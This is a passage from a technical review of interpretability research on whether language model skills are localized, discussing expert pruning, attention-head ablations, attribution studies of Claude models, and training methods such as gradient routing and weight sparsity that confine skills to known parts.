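The score in each domain fell most when the model lost that domain's experts, so every pair of domains forms a double dissociation. The effects are modest, since the model kept 83–88% of its accuracy in the affected domain. Dong and colleagues did not remove random sets of experts of the same size, but the small changes in the other two domains suggest that general damage was slight.

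The result also depends on how one ranks the experts. Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own importance score:

importance(e) = Σₜ wₑ ‖Eₑ(hₜ)‖ · [1 − cos(hₜ, hₜ + yₜ)]

Here wₑ is the expert's routing weight for token t, and ‖Eₑ(hₜ)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. The last factor is larger when yₜ, the combined output of the chosen experts, changes the direction of the residual stream more. With this score, removing the science-only experts lowered science accuracy by 12.7 points, but removing the coding-only experts lowered coding accuracy by only about 1 point. Dong and colleagues suspect that the domains' top experts overlapped more under this score, which left fewer single-domain experts to remove.

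In their main experiment, they deleted half of the experts in each layer. They ran the model on 25 problems from one domain, together with its own answers, and kept the 128 experts in each layer with the highest importance. They also tried keeping a random half, a half chosen with general web text, and a half chosen for six domains at once (the three above plus medicine, finance and operating a computer).

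| Experts kept per layer | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| 128 for maths | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| 128 for coding | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% |
| 128 for science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% |
| 128 for six domains | 75.9% | 57.6% | 70.4% |
| 128 at random | 8.3% | 21.0% | 35.0% |
| 128 for web text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% |

The random half did very badly, so the good scores within each domain depend on which experts are kept. The losses in other domains show that the best selection is partly specific to the domain. But experts chosen for a different domain still did better than random ones. On average, they preserved 72% of the matching experts' advantage over a random half in coding, 61% in maths and 24% in science. Coding and maths therefore seem to rely heavily on experts that are useful in several domains, while science relies more on its own.

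The half of the experts chosen for all six domains together did nearly as well on these tests as the halves chosen for each domain separately, so the domains can't each need a large separate set of experts. The shared half did worse in finance, where accuracy fell from 82.1% to 58.0%, compared with 78.8% for a half chosen for finance alone.

The experts chosen depend on the kind of writing as well as the subject, so the last row does not establish that maths and coding hardly use the experts that matter for ordinary text. When Dong and colleagues chose the experts with maths texts like those used in pre-training, accuracy on the maths test was only 29.3%. When they used the 25 problems without the model's answers, it was 66.0%. The "maths" experts therefore probably include some that the model needs for writing long solutions. Comparisons between maths, coding and science are more informative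 than the comparison with web text, because the calibration data (the texts used to choose experts) included the model's own answers in all three domains.

### Coding and general tests in larger and smaller models

In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) pruned models with 22 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Their method, REAP, scores each expert by its average wₑ‖Eₑ(h)‖ over only the tokens the router sends to it. Suppose one expert is active on 1% of tokens with an average contribution of 5, and another is active on 20% with an average of 1. Over 100 tokens, their contributions total 5 and 20, so a method based on totals would delete the rare expert first, while REAP would delete the common one first.

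For the two largest models, Lasby and colleagues used 12,228 samples to choose which experts to delete. The samples included programming tasks, requests to software tools and records of an AI system fixing software. The table shows the scores before and after they deleted half of the experts.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi-K2 (1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 → 61.9 | 63.1 → 62.4 |
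| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0 → 52.2 | 55.4 → 57.6 |
| Using tools | 69.0 → 67.4 | 66.6 → 56.4 |
| Eight multiple-choice tests | 75.0 → 69.2 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

Random guessing would average about 34 on the multiple-choice tests. Pruning removed about 14% of Qwen's above-chance accuracy on these tests and 31% of Kimi's, but at most 3% of either model's score for writing code. This is some evidence that the damage was selective, although Kimi also lost much of its ability to use tools, even though the calibration data covered tool use. Lasby and colleagues did not test keeping a random half of the experts. When they kept the most frequently used experts instead, the scores for writing code fell to 1.0 and 5.6, so the choice of experts matters.

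A better control comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they pruned once using code as the sample text and once using general web text. The table gives the scores after they removed a quarter of the experts, choosing them by either REAP or the total length of each expert's output vectors.

| Ranking method | Calibration text | Writing code | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | None | 55.8 | 72.1 |
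| Total output | Code | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| Total output | Web | 0.0 | 71.3 |
| REAP | Code | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| REAP | Web | 50.8 | 70.2 |

Ranking experts by total output produces a large double dissociation, but with REAP the difference is only a few points. A likely reason is that coding needs some experts that web text rarely activates. Ranking by total output removes these experts, while REAP can keep them because they contribute strongly when active. A researcher who used only one of these methods could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how separable the two abilities are.

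The score of 0.0 may also exaggerate the loss of coding ability, since some models pruned with web text could not write coherently at all. The coding tests require written answers, while the multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities of the options. The code samples were in chat format, so the removed experts may have been needed to write answers in that format rather than to program.

### Domain experts and driver experts

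The experts that a domain uses most need not be the ones on which its performance depends. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, call the former domain experts and the latter driver experts. They score how strongly expert e belongs to domain D by

S(e, D) = [1 − H(e, D)] · A(e, D)

A is how often the router chooses the expert on text from the domain. H is an entropy term, the average of −p log p, where p is the expert's routing weight. Driver experts are found by slightly adjusting the router's scores and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

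They then multiplied the router's scores for the selected experts by a factor below 1, such as 0.8, which usually reduces their influence without removing them. The table shows how many points three models lost on GSM8K as a result.

| Model | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.8 | 6.1 |

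Weakening driver experts did more damage than weakening domain experts in all three models, partly because Hu and colleagues had selected the driver experts for their effect on the output. But on MMLU, no drop exceeded 2.1 points, and two of the three models lost slightly more when the domain experts were weakened.

These results concern whether the experts are necessary for a domain, not whether they matter only to that domain. Hu and colleagues do not report how weakening the maths experts affects other domains, or how weakening random experts affects maths. Their domain score also does not compare domains, so an expert that the router uses heavily in every domain could count as a domain expert for each of them. Likewise, a driver expert for maths might be a driver for every domain. Hu and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose that driver experts share a computation that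 supports reasoning across domains.

### Experts or neurons

An expert used especially often for one domain also contains neurons for other domains, so removing the expert deletes those too. Zhou and colleagues, who found these neurons, report from ablation tests that the model relies on a domain's top neurons.

The top neurons also depend on the format of the text. Within the same subject or language, two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67% of their top neurons on average, and two samples of written answers shared 61%. A multiple-choice sample and a written one shared only 35%. This supports the suspicion that some of the apparent separation between domains in pruning experiments comes from differences in format.

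Pruning results do not clearly favour either neurons or experts as the unit to remove. Zhou and colleagues chose which neurons to keep across all experts by their importance, and compared the results with REAP, which removes whole experts, on 11 tests. When they removed a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash, their best method lowered the average score from 74.7 to 71.9, while REAP lowered it to 69.0. When they removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, their best method lowered the average from 78.5 to 52.7, while REAP lowered it to 60.8. The comparison is not quite fair to either method, because the REAP models had been pruned with different calibration data.

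That difference in calibration data could easily matter more than the unit removed. Zhou and colleagues used one of their methods to remove half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model then scored 4.0% on the MBPP programming problems when they had calibrated the method on eleven domains, and 66.8% when they had calibrated it on only the five domains with written answers.

Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and LaTeX commands. A single neuron inside an expert was often enough, whereas dense models usually needed several. The researchers infer that experts are coherent enough to study whole, and prefer them as the unit of analysis. But neurons that each represent one concept would be good units too. The test may also favour mixture-of-experts models, because it selects the best result from every expert in every layer, which gives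 them many more chances to succeed.

Neurons seem better than experts for locating domain-specific computation, because samples from one domain activate the same neurons more consistently than their routing to the same experts can explain. Removing whole experts may still be an adequate way to remove that computation if the experts are small. When half of the experts were pruned using REAP with code as calibration data, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, lost only 3% of its coding score, while Mixtral, which has eight, lost 44%. The models differ in other ways, but large experts would be expected to mix more functions. A direct comparison would delete equal numbers of weights from one model, either as whole experts or as selected neurons, and measure the damage to every domain.

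### Attention heads and shared experts

These pruning experiments all leave the attention heads in place. They can show that a set of experts is enough for maths when the rest of the model is intact, but not that maths as a whole is separable from other capabilities. If DeepSeek-R1 relies on a few heads to fetch numbers, as Llama-3.1-8B does, those heads might also serve science and coding, and pruning experts would not reveal that overlap.

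Another gap is that Dong and colleagues left shared experts, which process every token, out of their analysis of DeepSeek-R1. Part of the maths ability that R1 kept after losing its maths-only experts may therefore depend on its shared experts. Kimi-K2 also has one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer. Shared experts cannot explain the results for the Qwen models that Lasby and colleagues pruned, because those models have none.

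Researchers could test the shared experts by replacing their outputs with averages over texts from many domains, then measuring how much performance drops in each domain. If the shared experts mainly do general work, performance should drop in maths, coding and science. If it dropped much more in maths than in the others, the shared experts would contain some of the specialized computation that researchers have looked for in the routed experts. Researchers could also search for the attention heads that matter in each domain, leaving every expert in place, to see whether the model also moves information between tokens differently across domains.

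## Evidence from larger models

Apart from studies that prune experts in DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, nearly all the evidence about where skills are located comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Skills could be more localized in larger models, which have more room to give each skill its own parts, or more distributed, because larger models may also learn more general operations that many skills reuse.

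### Five heads at different sizes

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize skills more strongly, because removing five heads lowers their accuracy by more points. The GSM8K results in the paper only partly support this conclusion. The last column of the table shows each drop as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
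|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% |

Among the Llama models, accuracy fell by the fewest points in the smallest model, but that model started at only 32.9. As a share of starting accuracy, the drop was greatest in the smallest Llama model and least in the largest. In the Qwen models, the drop rose and then fell with model size on both measures.

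The other skills show no common trend either. On the MBPP programming problems, the Llama models lost 20–23% of their accuracy and the Qwen models lost 91–100%, so model family mattered far more than size. On rhyming, Llama-3.2-1B lost 79% and the two larger Llama models lost about 30%.

The result for Qwen-2.5-14B is hard to interpret because the intact model did much worse on GSM8K than the 7B model. The intact Qwen models' MBPP scores also fall as the models get larger, from 53.6% to 36.0%. The larger models seem unlikely to have been worse at maths and Python, so they may have lost marks for how they wrote their answers.

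Removing five heads also removes a smaller share of the larger model, 0.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 1.0% in Llama-3.2-1B, which makes the larger model's drop more impressive. The search may also miss more in larger models. Bair and colleagues used 100 evaluations for Llama-3.1-8B and 200 for the two smaller Llama models. With 300 evaluations, the drop for Llama-3.1-8B grew to 52.4 points, or 67% of its accuracy, close to the figure for the smallest model.

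These results show that maths can depend heavily on a few heads in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, but not that this dependence grows with size. On multiple-choice knowledge tests, the dependence seems to shrink with size, since a single head was critical in the two smaller Llama models but not in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Heads that share keys and values

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention stage matters more than the number of parameters. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values:

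headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i/r⌋

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query vector, and r is the number of query heads in a group. Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values per layer, so r is 7 and heads 0 to 6 all use the first set. Sharing keys and values saves memory because the model stores fewer of them for earlier tokens.

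Venkatesh compared Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with Pythia models, which use standard attention. The table shows how many ablations it took to do 80% of the possible damage on indirect object identification, continuation of repeated random sequences, and recall of facts that all three models in the family could recall.

| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
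| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not continue the sequences even when intact. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight ablations on facts, not one.

The Qwen circuits look far more concentrated, but each ablation probably removes much more from a Qwen model. Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. He lists head 7 in the 0.5B model, head 6 in the 1.5B model and head 0 in the 7B model as the most important for facts. Each is the first head of its group, as one would expect if all the heads in a group had received the same score.

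If each ablation disabled a whole group of heads, the Qwen models lost 6 or 7 heads on the names task, compared with 2 to 5 for the Pythia models. On repeated sequences, the two larger Qwen models lost up to 36 and 42 heads, compared with 22 and 28 for the two larger Pythia models. The facts task is the only one where the Qwen circuits still look more concentrated, and even there, Pythia-6.9B needed only 4 ablations when Venkatesh tested it on all the facts it could recall.

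Venkatesh did not test whether the ablations harmed unrelated skills. In the two larger Qwen models, both names and facts depended on heads in layer 0, the first layer, which suggests that these heads perform a step many tasks need. Bair and colleagues found a universal head, head 3, in the same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing it lowered scores by 40.5 points on maths and 43.5 on coding. Head 3 belongs to the same group as head 0, so the bottleneck Venkatesh found for facts may affect almost all tasks.

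Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. He gave the Pythia models sentences to complete and the Qwen models questions to answer. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) lists further differences in the type of MLP block, the rescaling step and the order of the stages. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP stages work in parallel, while in Qwen the MLP block receives the stream after attention has changed it. Removing attention from layer 0 therefore changes the input to that layer's MLP block in Qwen but not in Pythia, which might explain why the first layer is so critical in Qwen. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

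Model size had no consistent effect within the Pythia family. In Qwen, removing all the attention heads in layer 0 eliminated 36% of the 0.5B model's accuracy on facts, 97% of the 1.5B model's and 93% of the 7B model's. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but three sizes are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

Groups of attention heads that share keys and values may still be a useful unit of analysis. All the models that Bair and colleagues studied have such groups, because they use grouped-query attention. The researchers zeroed each head's output separately and sometimes found that several of a skill's five heads belonged to one group. For arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B, for example, three of the five were heads 13, 14 and 15 of layer 11.

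### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic has published detailed studies of the internals of its own commercial models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks that uses 30 million features, few of them active at once, instead of neurons.
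2. For a single prompt, copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer, and keep only the most important ones.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, then change each group's activity in the original model to check the predicted effects.

The third step describes the replacement model rather than Claude, so the fourth step is essential. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are successes. Because they copy the attention patterns, they cannot explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. The method explains answers to particular prompts, so it does not measure how much a skill depends on any one part of the model.

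Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" that they had found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, though they had to raise the new features to six times their normal activity. They could also change the language of the answer without changing the operation by replacing a different set of features.

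"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French. Two models are too few to establish that languages become less localized as models grow, and the measured overlap also depends on how finely the features divide concepts.

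The model added numbers using separate paths in parallel. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues consider this a particularly clear case of modularity because each path handles a different aspect of the answer and works fairly independently.

However, the modules are also active outside arithmetic questions. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count the years since 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Like the neurons that Feucht and colleagues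 found for sums and months, the feature seems to be part of an operation that the model reuses across several tasks. Removing it should therefore damage some citations as well as some sums, but leave sums with other final digits largely intact.

Almost every prompt involved several paths. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, features for Jordan and a general tendency to name a sport both pushed it towards "basketball". Disabling one path might therefore have little effect on the answer.

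### Disrupting a shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came closer to testing whole skills in a frontier model. They asked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain, a small shared store of information that many separate processes can use. To look for it, they computed for each layer ℓ

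J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Strengthening a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

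These directions can reveal steps that the model does not write down. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. About 25 such directions are typically active at once in those layers, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the stream.

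To disrupt the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so it could still produce its immediate output. They then ran fourteen tests, counting GSM8K with and without written reasoning as two.

| Effect of the disruption | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even at the heaviest setting | MMLU, finding the odd one out, answering with a phrase from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
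| Scores well below those of the intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, multi-step questions, translation, sonnets |
| Much smaller loss when the model wrote out its reasoning | GSM8K |

Subject matter does not explain the pattern, since MMLU and the trivia questions both require factual knowledge but only the trivia scores collapsed. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the workspace to combine inferred information flexibly, but not for shallow classification, comparison or one-step recall. The GSM8K comparison supports this because both tests used the same problems, and writing down intermediate results apparently reduced the need to keep them in the workspace.

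Answer format could explain some of the difference, since all five unaffected tasks let the model choose, classify or copy. The disruption may also remove words that the model needs a few tokens later, such as the name that answers a trivia question. But having to generate text cannot explain the whole difference, because the disruption impaired the model less on GSM8K when it had to write more.

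The results also do not form a double dissociation, because no intervention in the study impaired sentiment judgments while sparing multi-step questions. The tasks that failed may just be more fragile. The workspace is shared machinery, necessary for many skills but specific to none. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace consists of clearly separate modules.

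Researchers found that the model can represent the same information in separable ways. In one test, they gave the model a Spanish passage with various questions, and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of each question. The model then answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. Writing in a language therefore does not seem to depend on the same representation as naming it.

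Gurnee and colleagues also zeroed the outputs of the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best passed these directions from one token to another. The model's top prediction changed at 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. But when they injected a concept into the model's activity and asked what it noticed, it reported the concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%. A small set of heads in a frontier model can thus be critical for one ability and matter little for most text, although the researchers do not report how removing these heads affects maths, coding or translation.

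No one appears to have published a skill-by-skill ablation of a current frontier model. Outsiders can only try the method on open models, as the article *J-Space* does with a small one. Anthropic could find the heads that matter most for each skill in one of its current models, remove each set in turn, and run all fourteen tests after each removal.

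## Skills placed in known parts by training

When a search of an ordinary model finds no separate parts for a skill, the skill may be distributed or the search may have failed. A positive control, which is a model trained to keep the skill in a known place, would help distinguish these explanations. Such models also show what results the usual tests give when a skill has its own parts.

### Gradient routing

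In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, because the training program uses the gradients from each text to adjust the whole model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these adjustments, depending on the text. To confine a topic to known neurons and then remove it, they proceed as follows:

1. Add new neurons to a few layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On labelled tokens from the topic, lower or even reverse the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from these tokens.
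3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair general damage.

The method also affects text that nobody has labelled. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The words most aligned with that entry after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this effect absorption. Once the designated part contains a useful feature, it also helps with related text, so the other parts have less error to correct and don't learn the feature themselves.

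They also tested removal on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Zeroing these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the effect was not selective. It became selective only after a little training on general text and on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text.

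A researcher who ablated these neurons without knowing the model's training history would conclude, probably correctly, that they serve a general function. The routing scheme that Cloud and colleagues describe sends a skill to designated neurons but does not reserve them for that skill. Other text can still update these neurons, so the rest of the model can come to depend on them.

### Selective gradient masking

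Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, close this gap with selective gradient masking. They designate 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer, then treat three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Parts used for the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | All | Designated parts only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the designated parts | All except the designated parts |
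| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row trains the model to manage without the designated parts, which the researchers set to zero at the end.

In their first experiment, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and then removed Spanish. To imitate mistakes in labelling, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They measured how much Spanish reached the rest of the model by

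leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although even the largest was tiny. The method also raised the loss on English somewhat. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final English loss was about the same as that of a model trained without the labelled Spanish when that model was 80% of the way through training.

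A high loss on Spanish could merely mean that the damaged model assigns low probability to Spanish words in general. For their main comparisons, though not for leakage, Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a constant correction to each token's score before measuring the loss. The corrected losses are better evidence of lost competence than the raw losses in most studies of language neurons, though a constant correction cannot adapt to the language of each text.

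### Removing biology

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. They confined biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, to the designated parts and then removed it. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows compute penalties, or how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

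| Method | Biology | Related fields | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general topics because they used the saved compute to train on more general text. Gradient masking separated biology cleanly from general topics, but much less cleanly from neighbouring fields such as medicine and chemistry. This may be due to absorption. Most articles in those fields were unlabelled, so the designated parts could also learn from them, and removing those parts would then delete that knowledge.

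Shilov and colleagues also retrained the models on biology until their loss on it matched an ordinary model's. This took 350 steps for the gradient-masked model, 350 for the strictly filtered model and 325 for the weakly filtered one. The filtered models had been trained on far less biology in the first place, so they provide a comparison that Dhoka and colleagues lacked when they retrained damaged models. The similar step counts suggest that little useful biology survived the removal. When the researchers instead compared models with equal losses on general topics, the masked model at first relearned faster than the weakly filtered one, so some of the knowledge was probably only suppressed.

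The researchers applied representation misdirection to an ordinarily trained model, which then relearned biology in only 50 steps. This method retrains a model to corrupt its internal activity on unwanted text. The sevenfold difference does not measure how widely ordinary training spreads biology knowledge through a model, because representation misdirection is not designed to find and delete the parts responsible. A fairer comparison would delete the head and the 64 neurons in each layer that matter most for biology in an ordinary model of the same size. In the nearest existing experiment, Armstrong and colleagues removed the neurons most active on one academic subject, and the model kept much of its knowledge of that subject.

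However, the model with masked gradients was not good at biology even before the removal, when its compute penalty was 85%. Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser version with 256 designated neurons per layer, in which biology texts could also update the token vectors and the second matrix of every MLP block. The penalty before removal fell to 30%, but the penalty after removal also fell, to 88%. One would expect this if learning biology well requires changing weights that other topics use, though the additional neurons may account for part of the improvement.

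This control also helps with interpreting tests of sufficiency. The designated parts learned biology while the rest of the model was running, so they presumably rely on it for grammar, word meanings and whatever else a sentence about cells requires, and could hardly write about biology without it. Even a skill that researchers had deliberately placed in a few parts would therefore probably fail a sufficiency test, so the failure of Bair and colleagues' five heads to do maths without the others is weak evidence against localization.

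### Weight-sparse transformers

Training can also encourage separation without assigning any skill to a place. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually lowered the number kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

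They tested the models on 20 narrow tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss when they replaced the activity of everything outside it with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

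The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which type of mark closes the string.

Keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and removing only the circuits severely damaged it. Barez and colleagues report that circuits in ordinary models are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, but these circuits come close. Gao and colleagues did not show that the circuits are selective, because the two neurons and the parts of the attention head that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. In more complex tasks,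 concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work.

The follow-up study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Some of that compute is due to inefficient training, which leaves many neurons unused, and to the difficulty of computing efficiently with scattered weights, so the estimate overstates what separation itself requires. With the total number of weights fixed, increasing a model's sparsity made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions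 of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

### Expert divergence learning

Mixture-of-experts models already have separate parts, so developers only need to influence which text each part receives. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, add a penalty when different domains use the same experts:

penalty = −β · the average of ln[JSD(pⱼ, pₖ) + ε] over all pairs of domains j and k

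Here pⱼ is the router's average distribution over the experts on text from domain j, JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two such distributions, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a tiny constant. Because of the logarithm, the penalty changes fastest with divergence when two domains are routed almost identically. Raising the divergence from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the penalty as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

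The experiments used models of 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. The text was divided into either these three domains or 49 narrower ones: 24 topics in each language, plus maths. In the largest model, the average over seven tests rose from 35.6 without the penalty to 36.3 with three domains and 36.7 with 49. Half of the second gain comes from one test, ARC-Challenge, and several scores were not far above guessing. Still, the results suggest that this kind of separation does little harm to performance, since the models also predicted text slightly better.

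To test whether the experts had specialized, Li and colleagues shuffled the router's rows in one layer of the 15-billion-parameter model at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. In most layers this harmed the models trained with the penalty more than the ordinary one, and in layer 4 it harmed the 49-domain model far more. The experts had become less interchangeable, but this does not show that any domain depends on its own experts, because shuffling would be just as harmful if the experts specialized in brackets and word endings. To test whether maths depends on its own experts, Li and colleagues would have to remove the experts most used for maths and compare the damage to maths, English and Chinese, as Dong and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1.

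### Imposed and natural divisions

Developers need special training to separate skills, which suggests that skills do not separate cleanly by themselves. Michaud and colleagues moved a skill into fewer neurons by penalizing groups of weights. They point out that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep a circuit in particular neurons. The best evidence for this view is the comparison by Gao and colleagues, who used the same search on sparse and ordinary models with equal losses. However, they compared the size of circuits, and a large circuit could still be selective.

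The need for gradient routing is weaker evidence that ordinary training distributes capabilities across a model. Someone who wants the model's knowledge of biology in 64 chosen neurons has to direct it there, even if ordinary training would have put it in some other small set of neurons.

Separating two skills by training also doesn't show that a network would naturally divide them that way. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, and made it represent 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other. They report that a network trained on only one group can reconstruct the other with little error, so training separated two groups that naturally share most of their features. In a language model, the same team confined stories that mention trees or forests to their own neurons, though such stories are hardly a natural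 category either.

Some results connect imposed structure with what ordinary models learn. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method, though one shared error is weak evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, shuffling did the most harm in the same few layers with and without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty strengthened an existing division of labour.

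Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that a router separates domains only as far as their vectors differ. If so, Li and colleagues' penalty could have worked by making the router use existing differences between domains, or by making the domains' vectors less alike. Comparing the vectors in models trained with and without the penalty would help distinguish these explanations.

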